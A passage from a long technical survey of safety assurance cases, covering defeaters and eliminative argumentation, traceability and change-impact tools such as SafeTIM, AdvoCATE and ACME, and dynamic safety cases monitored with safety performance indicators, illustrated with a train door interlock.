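| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is actually a bat, not a bird | The speed readings in T-01 are wrong |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Tweety is a bird, but perhaps too young to fly | The 400 test commands did not include sliding wheels |

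Their main example is a keypad for entering settings on a medical device. The claim is that its markings are unambiguous, and the evidence is a design review that found no problems and logs with no user errors. The researchers refined their doubts about this claim into six specific ones. They considered four eliminated, including the possibility that the reviewers had looked at an old design. The two remaining doubts were whether the people in the trials were typical users and whether the conditions were typical.

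They wrote the result as 4|6, read as "four out of six", meaning that four of the six doubts had been eliminated. It isn't a probability, so it doesn't mean there is a two-thirds chance that the markings are clear. The number of remaining doubts is more informative than the total. If someone added five trivial doubts and eliminated them all, the score would rise to 9|11, but the same two doubts about the users and conditions would remain.

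On this view, a successful test has no value as evidence until someone identifies the doubt it removes. The 400 commands in T-01 help to remove the doubt about whether software release 2.1 still has the low-speed fault from the first tests, but they do not reduce the doubt about sliding wheels.

A hazard can also be a doubt about a safety claim. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, gives the presence of a hazard as an example of a rebutting defeater, because it contradicts the claim that the system is safe. An engineer can therefore link an uncontrolled hazard in the log to the claim it contradicts.

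BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company added this method, now called eliminative argumentation, to GSN. The company asks its engineers to record every doubt and to argue that the system is unsafe. It reasons that confirmation bias will then lead them to look for faults. The paper is the company's account of its own work, so it shows that the method is usable in industry but not that it finds more faults.

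Doubts can also serve as a plan for future work. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a doubt that a sorting routine may contain a defect. Code inspection and unit tests have given acceptable results, which together justify moderate confidence. A formal proof would raise confidence to high, but nobody has completed it, so its box in the diagram is labelled "UNA", for unavailable. Readers can see what evidence exists, what is still to come and how much difference it should make, whereas in an ordinary GSN diagram they can confuse planned evidence with finished evidence.

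### Doubts in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) made a systematic search for defeaters part of a stricter method for writing assurance cases. It requires "indefeasible" confidence, which means that engineers must have considered the credible objections thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that engineers may still have doubts, but must have identified them and be confident that they would not matter.

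A companion report, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), sets out exact rules for the effect of a doubt. Anyone can attach one to any part of the argument, even with a vague statement such as "I think there is something wrong here". It is a bare doubt until someone investigates it. Each claim in the argument is true, false or unsupported, and its status depends on what has happened to the doubts about it:

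| State of the doubt | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| Nobody has finished investigating it | Unsupported |
| The investigation confirms it | Unsupported, and the engineers must change the argument or the system |
| The investigation refutes it | None, and the doubt can stay in the case as a comment |
| The engineers have accepted and justified it as residual | None |

An unsupported claim also leaves the claims above it unsupported. In the train example, Q-01 would leave C-01 (the interlock keeps the doors locked) unsupported, then the claim that the train meets its door requirement, and finally the claim that the train is safe. In the ordinary diagram of this argument, Q-01 was a note beside C-01 that a hurried reader could overlook. Under these rules the case is "open", and nobody can treat it as complete.

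Confirming a doubt leaves a claim unsupported but does not prove it false, because the doubt may not be the exact opposite of the claim. For example, even if sliding wheels can look like a standstill, the doors may still stay locked, because they release only when someone also sends the command.

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with an electrician who has installed a light. The argument is that the light works because the bulb, switch and wiring are all in order. Someone then objects that any of them might fail soon. The bulb is a long-life LED, which answers the objection for the bulb, but nobody has looked into the switch or the wiring, so the doubt remains and the main claim is unsupported. The engineers then define a working light as one that works now and should last for a stated time, add a branch about future failures to the argument, and mark the doubt as "addressed".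 The doubt revealed that the word "works" in the main claim was vague and that some evidence was missing.

The latest version of GSN also lets reviewers add challenges to a diagram and put a large X over a refuted claim. Experts have to judge the effect on other claims. The Assurance 2.0 rules are easier to automate and harder to ignore, although a person still has to decide whether a doubt affects the claim it points to. The rules also give a team with a deadline a reason not to record doubts, because a single recorded doubt keeps the case open.

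Experts disagree about whether the final reviewers should see resolved doubts. A colleague of the report's authors argues that an assurance case is "a brief, not a debate", but a reviewer who shares a doubt will want to know how the engineers dealt with it. The Assurance 2.0 software can show or hide resolved doubts, which seems a sensible compromise, provided the reviewer controls the setting.

### Does writing down doubts reduce bias?

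People asked to list doubts may not list the right ones. Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that the method replaces the question of whether the evidence is enough with the question of whether anyone has missed a doubt. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues report that engineers often struggle to find defeaters systematically. Without a method, the results depend on the reviewers' expertise and can suffer from the same confirmation bias that defeaters are supposed to counter.

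*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) concludes that improving the process will help more than inventing new notations or tools. Its method is to look for ways the system may not be safe. The Nimrod case supports this view, because adding a new kind of box to the diagram would not have led anyone to inspect the aircraft.

### Defeater Cards

A short label in a diagram has little room for the origin of a doubt or the reasons for dismissing it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for each one. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good documentation, and arranged the fields under six questions:

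| Part of the card | Fields |
|---|---|
| General data | Identifier, tag, type, version, date, status |
| What? | The part of the argument in doubt, a description, the source of the doubt |
| Why? | Reasons, underlying assumptions, severity |
| Who? | The expertise of the people involved, and any automated tools, such as a language model that suggested the doubt |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, phase of the system's life |
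| Where? | Component, operating conditions |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, their reliability and limitations, residual risks |
| Comments | Anything else, including disagreements |

The status can be open, mitigated or residual. The form has no field for the person who must resolve the doubt. The "who" fields describe professional backgrounds and, by design, do not identify individuals. This may suit a card that other organisations will reuse, but a project would need to add an owner, as the Ministry of Defence does for each control in a hazard log.

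One of the two worked examples concerns a drone that flies out of its pilot's sight. The drone combines radar, a camera and signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. The safety argument was based on the assumption that several sensors would make detection more reliable. In some conditions their readings conflicted, and the drone switched between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it in 15 of 100 test missions. Poor calibration made the problem worse because combining the sensors then amplified their errors. The proposed mitigation would stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, and the doubt is still open.

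Because all this is on one card, a reader can check it and find problems. The new limit on the camera's angle deals with glare but not with radar clutter, which the card also lists as a cause. The card attaches the doubt to claim C3.2, while the paper's text calls the claim G1.2 and words it slightly differently. In a real project, an engineer searching for doubts about G1.2 would not find this one.

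The other card is about a circuit made of DNA, a technology that could one day control drug delivery in the body. The circuit has to detect the order in which its inputs arrive, but in laboratory experiments its timing consistently drifted when certain binding regions were six or seven units long. The card lists a mitigation that standardises the input concentrations and allows lengths of five to seven units, which still includes the lengths that caused trouble. Later tests came within 5% of the predicted timing, so the mitigation may work, but the card doesn't explain why the longer regions are now acceptable. Its status is "mitigated", although temperature and ageing chemicals remain as risks, so a reader who looked only at the status could easily think the matter was closed.

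Gohar and colleagues published 12 more cards covering seven systems. They wrote and assessed these examples themselves and left user studies to future work. The cards make some errors easier to spot, including the ones above, but nobody has measured how long the cards take to complete or whether engineers find more doubts with them. The researchers also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills in cards about minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones to make its safety case look thorough. A reviewer can counter this by looking for doubts independently before reading the cards.

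### Closing a doubt or accepting it

Engineers can justifiably close a doubt when evidence refutes it, or when they have changed the system or the argument so that it no longer applies. In both cases they should keep the record, as with entries in a hazard log, and link it to the evidence. A doubt's age or an approaching milestone does not justify closing it.

For the train, the next step depends on a wheel-slide test:

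| Situation | What the engineers do with Q-01 |
|---|---|
| The sensor reports movement in every slide | Close it as refuted, with a link to the test report |
| The sensor reports a standstill during a slide | Confirm it, add a sensor on an axle without brakes, repeat the test, and close it as addressed if the new design passes |
| The test can't take place before the train enters service | Keep it open, and require the guard to check that the train has stopped before releasing the doors |

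Accepting a doubt as residual is a different decision, because the doubt may be correct. Bloomfield and colleagues require a written justification that the risk is tolerable, considering both likelihood and impact. Diemert and colleagues consider it impractical to demand that no residual doubt remain. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), say that engineers usually work qualitatively, reducing doubts until they judge them no longer significant. Some researchers calculate confidence numerically instead, but the results depend on the same kind of judgement.

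Q-01 would fail this test at present. If the doubt is correct, a passenger could die, and nobody yet knows how likely a false standstill is. A doubt about whether the test recorder's clock was two seconds slow would pass, because the doors stayed locked throughout and the exact time of each command doesn't matter.

Someone also has to review the accepted doubts together. Hawkins and colleagues point out that separate lines of argument can share a weakness. If the interlock tests, the brake tests and the maintenance checks all rely on the same model of speed recorder, three small doubts about its accuracy are one larger doubt that affects much of the safety case.

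Some doubts concern conditions that the developer does not control and cannot fully test before release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls these "contextual" and suggests monitoring the safety case in operation as one way to manage them. On the train, a successful wheel-slide test would cover only the rail conditions the engineers reproduced. The operator could compare the sensor's readings with the train's speed measured by satellite each autumn, and reopen Q-01 if the sensor ever reported a standstill while the train was moving.

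## Software that links hazards, arguments and evidence, 2010 to 2026

In *Safety Evidence Traceability*, Nair, de la Vara and colleagues examined a railway project's hazard log with more than 500 entries and more than 2,500 links from safety requirements to six other kinds of artefact. A typical project of that type has around 10,000 requirements. Nobody can check that many links by hand after every change, so researchers have tried to store hazards, arguments and evidence in a form that software can search and check.

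### Types of record and types of link

Software can search a safety case only if each record has a type and each link has a defined meaning. A plain cross-reference between a test report and a claim does not show whether the test supports or contradicts the claim. A metamodel defines the types of record a project can keep, the fields in each, and the links that can connect them.

Nair and colleagues built a metamodel for safety evidence called SafeTIM. Its main types look like this when applied to the train:

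| Type | Content | On the train |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | Any item that people make or use during the system's life | The interlock test report, T-01 |
| Version | One state of an artefact | Version 3 of T-01 |
| Claim | A statement about safety | C-01, that the interlock keeps the doors locked |
| Piece of evidence | The use of an artefact for or against a claim | T-01 as support for C-01 |
| Argument | The reason why the evidence is valid for the claim | Why 400 commands on a real train are a fair test |
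| Activity and technique | The work that produced the artefact, and the method | Testing on a real train |
| Provenance | Who created, changed, evaluated or approved the item, and when | The test engineer's name and the date |

An artefact and its use as evidence have separate statuses, each of which can be "to validate", "valid", "approved" or "revoked". When new interlock software arrives, T-01 can remain "approved" as a document because it still accurately describes the old software, but its use as evidence for C-01 goes back to "to validate". If T-01 also supports a claim about another class of train that keeps the old software, the status of that use does not change.

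SafeTIM also records whether one piece of evidence confirms, supports, challenges or refutes another. Nair and colleagues compared the metamodel with documents from one automotive and two railway projects, and found every type of record and link in them, although the safety cases did not state their arguments explicitly. They found no evidence that challenged or refuted a claim. They suggest this is because they saw only the final documents, but one would also expect it if engineers had looked only for favourable evidence. The comparison shows that real projects already hold the information SafeTIM needs, but the researchers left it to later case studies to test whether using SafeTIM would help engineers find problems sooner.

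### The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel

The Object Management Group, which issues software modelling standards, publishes a broader metamodel, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). The people behind GSN and CAE helped develop it. *ACCESS* explains that both notations started as ways of writing documents, in which a circle labelled "fault tree" only names the evidence. A computer cannot use the label to open the fault tree or tell whether it has changed.

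An assurance case in SACM is a package that can contain three kinds of package. Argument packages hold the claims and reasoning. Artefact packages hold records of the evidence and its history. Terminology packages define terms, so the train's engineers could use one to define "moving" as 3 km/h or faster. Any element can cite any other, so a reader can go directly from a claim to the record of a file, and from there to the file itself. An element can also contain a rule for software to run, which is useful for checking evidence.

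### AdvoCATE

NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Assurance Case Automation Toolset (AdvoCATE), one of the best-known of these tools. Denney and Pai describe it in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, and they and their colleagues have used it on safety arguments for unmanned aircraft. Each node in its GSN diagrams can link to outside items such as hazard logs, requirements, design models, test results and operating records. Nodes can also carry data about their subject, and a user can write a query to get a smaller view of the argument. For the train, an engineer might ask for only the claims about hazards that could kill a passenger. This would help with diagrams several yards long, like those Haddon-Cave complained about.

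AdvoCATE can also use patterns to assemble arguments from existing records. A pattern is an argument with blanks, such as "[hazard] is under control because the system meets [requirement], as [evidence] shows". The user supplies a table of values for the blanks, and the software produces one branch for each row. The train's table would have a row for H-01, the door opening at speed, with its requirement and test report. The row for H-02, the doors staying locked in an emergency, would have no test report, so its branch would end in a visible gap.

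When the system changes, engineers can update AdvoCATE's table and regenerate the argument instead of working out which parts of the old one are affected. However, Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues point out in *Checkable Safety Cases* that the table refers to hazards and requirements by text identifiers, so an engineer still has to notice that the argument is out of date. A related method from York links directly to the models and regenerates the affected argument after every change, even if the change doesn't affect safety.

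A pattern also applies the same reasoning to every hazard, whether or not it fits. For H-01, the pattern above would leave out the question about sliding wheels unless its author had included a blank for open doubts.

### A new interlock version arrives

Generating an argument again does not tell engineers which tests to repeat. Jaradat and Graydon, in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, written with Iain Bate, propose four annotations for each item of evidence:

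- its own version number
- an input manifest, which lists everything the evidence was based on, with versions
- the phase of the project in which engineers obtained it
- the clause of the safety standard that requires it, if there is one

Claims and context also record the version of any design document they mention. Software can then compare each manifest with the current versions of the artefacts it lists. For a manifest {(a₁, v₁), …, (aₙ, vₙ)}, the evidence is out of date if any artefact aᵢ now has a version later than vᵢ. Programmers have long used the same comparison to decide which parts of a program to rebuild.

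Suppose the supplier sends the train builder release 2.2 of the interlock software. The manifest for T-01 lists release 2.1. An engineer searches for all evidence based on a release older than 2.2 and everything that depends on that evidence. The search finds T-01, then C-01, then the claim that the train meets its door requirement, and then H-01. A second search, for other records linked to the interlock, finds Q-01 and H-02.

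The engineer now reads the supplier's notes, which describe two changes. The fault display has new wording, and the software treats the train as stationary after half a second at zero speed instead of two. The second change will let passengers off sooner, but it also affects the logic that keeps the doors locked.

| Record | Why the search found it | What the engineer decides |
|---|---|---|
| T-01, the test report | It covers release 2.1 | Repeat all 400 commands on a real train |
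| C-01, the claim about the interlock | It depends on T-01, and its context names release 2.1 | Treat it as unsupported for 2.2 until the new tests pass |
| Q-01, the doubt about sliding wheels | It is a doubt about C-01 | Run the wheel-slide test before installing 2.2, since a shorter slide could now look like a standstill |
| H-02, doors locked in an emergency | The interlock can make it more likely | Test the emergency release with 2.2 |

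The search did not return the fault tree for H-01, because that tree covers random hardware failures and its manifest contains no software. The search took seconds, but all four decisions had to be made by someone who understood the doors.

Jaradat and Graydon give the example of a fuel gauge for heavy vehicles. Engineers merge two parts of its software architecture, which moves from version 1.0 to 1.1. They might update the claims about the gauge's functions but forget a separate analysis showing that the program could not get stuck in a useless loop. The comparison would flag that analysis because its manifest lists version 1.0.

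If the inputs also had manifests, the search could go further back. For example, life tests of a component might supply failure rates to an FMEA, whose results are then used in a fault tree. The search could trace a change in the life tests to the fault tree, a link that a GSN diagram leaves out. The researchers had not built or tested any of this when they proposed it.

### Warnings when someone adds a hazard

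Comparing versions cannot reveal that a claim is missing. If an engineer adds a new hazard to the log, every existing manifest may still be up to date even though no claim in the argument covers that hazard.

Cârlan and colleagues' "checkable" argument fragments address this. The strategy "argue over each hazard in turn", which is just text in an ordinary GSN diagram, links directly to the hazard list in a checkable fragment, and each goal beneath it links to one hazard. The software warns the engineer that the argument is incomplete if any hazard on the list has no matching goal. Software can check requirements in the same way, and can also look for links to deleted items.

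Their example is a car that drives itself through urban junctions. They made several changes to its requirements and recorded the warnings:

- They added a requirement after deciding to use cameras for short-range sensing. The software warned that no claim covered it.
- They changed the words "medium range zone" to "long range zone" in another requirement. The software marked the earlier verification as outdated, because sensing at long range needs different capabilities.
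- They deleted a requirement to detect small objects and potholes. The software reported a broken link from the claim that the car met it.

The third change deleted the requirement, and the stated reason was that detecting potholes and small objects hindered the system's performance. An engineer could remove the warning by deleting the claim as well. Every link would then be correct, but the car would no longer have to detect obstacles that could affect its handling. The check only detects inconsistencies between records, so someone still has to assess whether the change was safe.

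These warnings are more specific than those of an older tool, MMINT-A, which marks every part of the argument that refers to a changed item and then marks related parts for rechecking. However, the new checks respond only to changes that their writers anticipated. Cârlan and colleagues suggest using MMINT-A for the rest. They also acknowledge that their method needs structured models of the hazards, requirements and design, while many older systems have only text documents.

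### Comparing two versions of a system

A reviewer approving an update needs to see what has changed since the last approval and why. *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) builds on SAFA, a tool that reads records from the systems where developers already keep them. SAFA follows the links from a requirement to design decisions, code and tests, and draws them as an "artefact tree". It then compares the current tree with an earlier baseline and colours additions green, deletions red and modifications blue.

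The researchers added links from this "delta tree" to the fault tree and the safety case, and tried this on emergency-response drones. The drones must not enter restricted airspace, where they could collide with other aircraft. In the earlier design, a drone checked for restrictions continuously while flying autonomously. In the new design, it runs a less demanding check each time it plans a flight path.

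The high-level requirement to fetch airspace data has not changed, so someone who read only the requirements would miss the design change. The delta tree shows the old design decision and its code in red and the new ones in green. Links lead from these to a fault called "drone operates on stale restricted-airspace data" and then to the claim that the airspace hazard is under control. An analyst can see the need to ask whether, if the authorities close an area after take-off, the drone will receive the new data before it gets there.

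In the team's 2019 study of SAFA, safety experts stressed that they needed to know the reason for each change. Under the newer proposal, developers therefore record their reason and the alternatives they considered when they replace a design decision linked to the fault tree. They do the same for code through a form in the programming environment, which also shows which fault the code helps to prevent. Recording the reason at the time should be much easier than remembering it a year later. The 2023 paper demonstrates the method with examples but does not test whether it helps analysts catch more of the dangerous changes.

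### Rules stored with the evidence

An up-to-date test report or spreadsheet can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. The ACCESS method uses SACM to attach a rule to each item of evidence, and its software, ACME, runs the rules whenever an engineer evaluates the safety case. In the first five of the method's seven steps, engineers plan the case, create it, refine it, verify the artefacts behind it and evaluate the result. The last two steps concern systems in operation.

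One example comes from an underwater robot. The power supply for its obstacle sensor has a spreadsheet of failure rates, in failures per billion hours. The engineers want to know what share of failures in safety-related parts is either harmless or caught by a safety mechanism:

share = 1 − (dangerous failures that nothing catches ÷ all failures of safety-related parts)

In the published part of the spreadsheet, the safety-related parts have a total failure rate of 129. Uncaught dangerous failures account for 8.5 of that (3 from a diode, 4.5 from an inductor and 1 from a microcontroller). The remaining 93.4% (1 − 8.5/129) are safe or caught. The rule requires more than 90%, so the evidence passes.

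The microcontroller contributes only 1 to the uncaught total because error correction catches 99% of its 100 memory failures. If its manufacturer lowered that rate to 90%, the uncaught total would rise to 17.5, the share would fall to 86.4%, and ACME would mark the evidence as failed the next time it ran the rule. Someone who only checked that the spreadsheet existed would miss the problem.

ACME can also send a mathematical proof to Isabelle, a program that checks each step. When the researchers inserted an error into a proof that the robot's safety controller could never deadlock, the failure appeared beside the evidence in the GSN diagram.

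The rules themselves can be wrong. According to the paper, one of the published rules should check transitions t4, t5 and t6 in the controller, but the code looks up t4, t6 and t7. This may be a harmless slip in preparing the paper. In a real project, a similar slip could leave a dangerous transition unchecked while the software reported success. Rules therefore need reviews and version numbers, like any other evidence.

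### Searches that find too much or too little

In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed methods published from 2000 to 2020. They searched databases and conference proceedings and found 65 papers describing 26 approaches. Fifteen of the approaches identified only the parts of a safety case that a change affected directly, leaving engineers to trace the further consequences. Nine gave no guidance on updating the case, and only two measured the size of a change's effect.

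The reviewers rate 17 of the 26 methods as liable to flag parts that a change does not affect. Too many false alarms can be dangerous, because an engineer who has dismissed 50 warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it. Most of the methods that avoid false alarms do so by handling only particular kinds of change or system. The reviewers helped create some of the methods they rated, including the checkable fragments, which they rated well for accuracy. They acknowledge that they may have misread methods with little documentation.

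Quantitative methods can reduce false alarms for hardware. One of the two approaches, developed by Jaradat and Bate, expresses a change as a new failure rate and calculates its effect on the whole system. In the earlier example with two sensors and a valve, the yearly limit of 10⁻³ holds as long as each sensor's chance of failing stays below about 3.1%. Any change that keeps it below that figure affects the fault tree but not the higher goals. Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, extends the idea with "safety contracts", which state what a component guarantees and under what assumptions. Software design errors have no comparable failure rate, so the calculation does not apply to them.

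The review found no method that handled a change in an assumption about the operating context. This gap matters because such changes, like the train operator's switch to an annual sensor check, can happen without any new version to compare.

### Evidence from practice

Engineers have used far less automation than the research literature might suggest. de la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016), in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, received 97 valid responses from people in 28 countries and 16 fields, with aerospace the most common. They asked how people worked out the effects of a change, depending on what had changed:

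| What changed | Respondents who traced the effects entirely by hand |
|---|---|
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68.1% |
| Safety cases | 56.1% |
| Safety analysis results | 40.8% |
| Requirements | 40.0% |
| Source code | 31.5% |

None of the 26 approaches handled assumptions well, and assumptions were also the least automated in practice. Half of the respondents who answered the question said insufficient tool support was a problem in most or all of their projects. Respondents named 98 different tools, but only Excel and in-house software were used for every kind of artefact.

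More worryingly, 28.8% of the 73 people who knew how often changes affected their safety cases said "never" or "in few projects". De la Vara and colleagues suggest that engineers may write the safety case after most changes are over, that many changes may not affect it, or that engineers may be failing to update it when they should.

The respondents volunteered through mailing lists and professional groups, so they may not be typical. The figures are also old. De la Vara was inviting engineers to take part in November 2013 (*Survey on safety evidence change impact analysis*, 2013), and companies may well use better tools now.

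The survey found no strong relationship between more automation and fewer problems. Tools may still help, because companies with the hardest projects may buy the most tools, which could hide any benefit. The case for automation therefore has to come from direct comparisons, and there are few of these. Nair, de la Vara and colleagues had already called for more research in industry in *SLR on Evidence Classification, Structuring and Assessment for Safety* (2012), their review of 217 studies of safety evidence.

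ACCESS includes one small comparison, in which three engineers with roughly equal expertise each developed the same two subsystems and their assurance cases. One used text documents, another used general modelling tools, and the third used ACME.

| Subsystem | Text documents | General modelling tools | ACME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 505 minutes | 262 minutes | 87 minutes |
| Navigation unit | 1,143 minutes | 502 minutes | 105 minutes |

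The comparison slightly understates the modelling tools' advantage, because the engineer using text documents could not do the last two steps. The five steps that everyone completed on the power supply took 505 minutes with documents, and 185 and 83 minutes with the modelling tools. Nearly all of the difference came from verification and evaluation, which took 380 minutes with documents and 4 minutes with ACME.

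The difference is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but with only one engineer per method, nobody can separate the effect of the software from the skill of the person using it. The researchers also did not count mistakes. They did not change a finished system and time the update, which would have been the best test of maintenance. ACME should be fast enough for most projects, since it evaluated the researchers' largest real set of models, with 5,689 elements, in 4.1 seconds. It ran out of memory on an artificial set with more than 500 million elements.

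### The cost of links and the risk of trusting them

The main objection to all these methods is that someone has to create the links and keep them correct. If checking one link takes five minutes, checking the 2,500 in the railway hazard log would take one person about five weeks. Engineers under pressure may record only the links that a standard requires, and then change the system without updating them. Searching outdated links can give false reassurance. Nair and colleagues list both the effort and the difficulty of trusting the links among the main challenges.

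Part of the answer is to record fewer links, each for a known purpose. On the train, the link from the maintenance assumption to C-01 matters because a passenger could die if the assumption is false. A link from every meeting note to every requirement it mentions would probably never be worth the effort. Collecting links and reasons in the tools developers already use also reduces the work.

Reviewers can also check a sample of the links. If they pick 60 of the 2,500 at random and find all of them correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are wrong. Sampling cannot find links that nobody recorded, so they should also pick a few physical parts and ask an engineer what each one affects. On the train, this might reveal that the emergency release shares a circuit with the interlock.

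The other half of the objection is that an argument can be bad even when all its links are complete. The Nimrod team could have linked hazard H73 to a control, a risk category and an analysis, and passed every automated check, even though the analysis described fire protection that the aircraft did not have. The links could only have led a sceptical reviewer to the analysis, which the reviewer would still have had to compare with the aircraft. Links therefore answer the objection only in part, which is a good reason not to use the percentage of complete links as a measure of safety.

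### Language models as authors and critics

Language models can work from ordinary text, which makes them attractive for projects whose hazard analyses and requirements were never written as structured models. They can draft claims, suggest links and propose defeaters. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang hoped that future AI would separate harmless changes from those that might affect safety, and recommend how to handle the latter.

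A language model can propose a wrong link that looks as reasonable as a correct one. Suppose a model proposes the 2,500 links for the railway project and gets 95% of them right. The other 125 look no different, so an engineer has to review all 2,500 to find them. Using the model saves time only if reviewing a link is quicker than creating it. The model may also miss links, and an engineer who reviews only its list will not find those.

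The consequences of a language model's mistake depend on the task. If the model raises a foolish doubt about the interlock, an engineer loses a few minutes dismissing it. If it wrongly links a test to a claim, it may hide that nobody has tested the claim. Language models are therefore safer for reviewing safety cases than for writing them, provided that engineers do not treat a short list of objections as a sign that the argument is sound. A project could measure how well a model reviews by planting errors in an old safety case and counting how many it finds. The project should also avoid relying on a model to check its own draft, since the same misunderstanding could affect both the draft and the check.

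De la Vara and colleagues explain that in many industries, people must formally review a tool's output unless the tool is "qualified", meaning that someone has formally established that its output is suitable. A language model is hard to qualify because a small change in the wording of a request can change its answer. Engineers can still use the output if they record where it came from. SafeTIM has fields for an item's creator and approver, and Gohar and colleagues' Defeater Cards have a field for any automated tool that suggested a doubt. For the train, a link proposed by a model could start with the status "to validate" and stay out of the baseline until a named engineer had read both records and approved it.

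## Updating the safety case from operating data, 2015 to 2026

The switch to an annual check of the train's speed sensor changes no record in the safety case, so engineers cannot detect it by comparing versions. To detect such a change, they have to compare the claims in the safety case with data from the system in use.

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed building this comparison into the safety case itself. In a dynamic safety case, engineers check claims against operating data and revise any that the data contradict. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney complains of a perception that safety cases are approved and then forgotten, and would rather people used them to govern their daily work. Researchers have since applied dynamic safety cases to aircraft, cars and robots, and more recently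 to general-purpose AI models.

### Monitors and rules

The 2015 method has four activities, which continue for as long as the system operates:

1. **Identify** the sources of uncertainty in the safety case, such as assumptions that could stop being true.
2. **Monitor** them by collecting operating data.
3. **Analyse** the data and update confidence in the claims they affect.
4. **Respond** by changing the system, the way people operate it, or the safety case.

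Rules connect the monitors to the argument. Each rule pairs a condition with an action. The action may change the argument directly, for example by removing a branch that relied on a failed assumption, or it may create a task for an engineer. For the train, three invented rules might be:

| Monitor | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the last sensor check | More than six months ago | Mark A-01 as false and C-01 as unsupported, and alert the maintenance manager |
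| Sensor reading compared with satellite speed | The sensor reports a standstill at 3 km/h or faster | Mark C-01 as unsupported, alert the engineer working on Q-01, and have guards check that the train has stopped |
| Door log | A door releases at 3 km/h or faster | Withdraw the trains and start an investigation |

The rule about sensor checks would catch the switch to annual maintenance, provided that the maintenance company's records reach the software.

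The slides *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) show how the AdvoCATE tool can attach conditions to individual items of evidence. For example, an item might count only while a sensor signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. The tool colours the evidence green, orange or red and passes the colours up the argument. A goal is green only if all the goals below it are green. Under the strict rule for red, a goal turns red if any sub-goal is red, while the permissive rule also requires that no sub-goal is green. As written, the permissive rule gives no colour to a goal with one red sub-goal and one green one. The strict rule suits safety arguments better, because a claim that needs all its sub-claims fails if any of them fails.

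The slides also separate updates during a mission from updates between missions. If a camera loses sight of the runway markings, the aircraft has seconds to react. If such losses slowly become more frequent, engineers can study the trend over weeks or months.

The traditional view, which the slides summarise, is that a safety argument that needs updating in service was invalid from the beginning. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, takes a middle position: the argument should never be invalid after release, but operating data can show that it needs an update before the risk becomes unreasonable. If the argument did not have to be valid at release, a company could release a system on thin evidence and promise to monitor it, but monitoring does not make up for an inadequate argument.

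### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to monitor their safety cases with safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard defines each indicator as a metric, backed by evidence, that engineers compare with a limit to test one of the safety case's claims. A count of emergency stops becomes a safety performance indicator when engineers set a limit for it and link it to a claim that would be in doubt if the count exceeded that limit. They also need to state the exposure, which is the period or number of operations the count covers, since "no more than three" could mean three in a day or three in a decade.

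Lagging indicators count harm and failures that have already happened, such as doors that released at speed. Leading indicators give warning beforehand. On the train, an example would be the number of times the sensor wrongly reported a standstill, whether or not anybody tried to open a door. Under UL 4600, lagging indicators alone are not enough, because a company that relied on them would be waiting for accidents.

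A breach puts the claim in doubt until someone has investigated. Under the standard it means that the claim is false, but in practice the monitor may be at fault, for instance if the satellite receiver gives a wrong speed as the train leaves a tunnel. An indicator within its limit does not prove its claim, and is weaker evidence for the claim than a breach is against it. The sensor could agree with the satellite on every journey while a wiring fault allowed the interlock to release the doors.

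### Checking the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom worked for Volkswagen group companies, point out that relying on indicators is itself an argument, which people usually leave unstated. Their version has three branches: engineers must define enough good indicators, collect and analyse breaches in time, and respond effectively. The response can involve the safety case, the system or its operation. Examples include lowering vehicles' speed, keeping them out of certain areas and grounding the whole fleet.

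They then looked for objections to each branch. A large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator, and a leading indicator may not give enough warning. To find out whether such objections are true in a particular fleet, they propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators:

| Sign of trouble | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| An indicator for a high-level claim is in breach, but none below it gave warning | The lower-level indicators do not predict serious problems |
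| The same indicator goes into breach again before analysts have dealt with the last breach | The safety team cannot keep up |
| Analysts find no conclusive cause | The system records too little diagnostic data |
| Breaches continue after a repair or restriction | The response did not work |

These questions are useful to a reviewer even without software. However, Ratiu and colleagues present them as initial work that they had not yet validated. Also, an unexpected breach high in the argument may mean that someone has already been injured.

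### From a safety target to an indicator

In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) use the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers it along the centre line of the runway. The hazard is that the aircraft moves too far from the line, and the harm to avoid is that it runs off the side of the runway, which is called a runway excursion.

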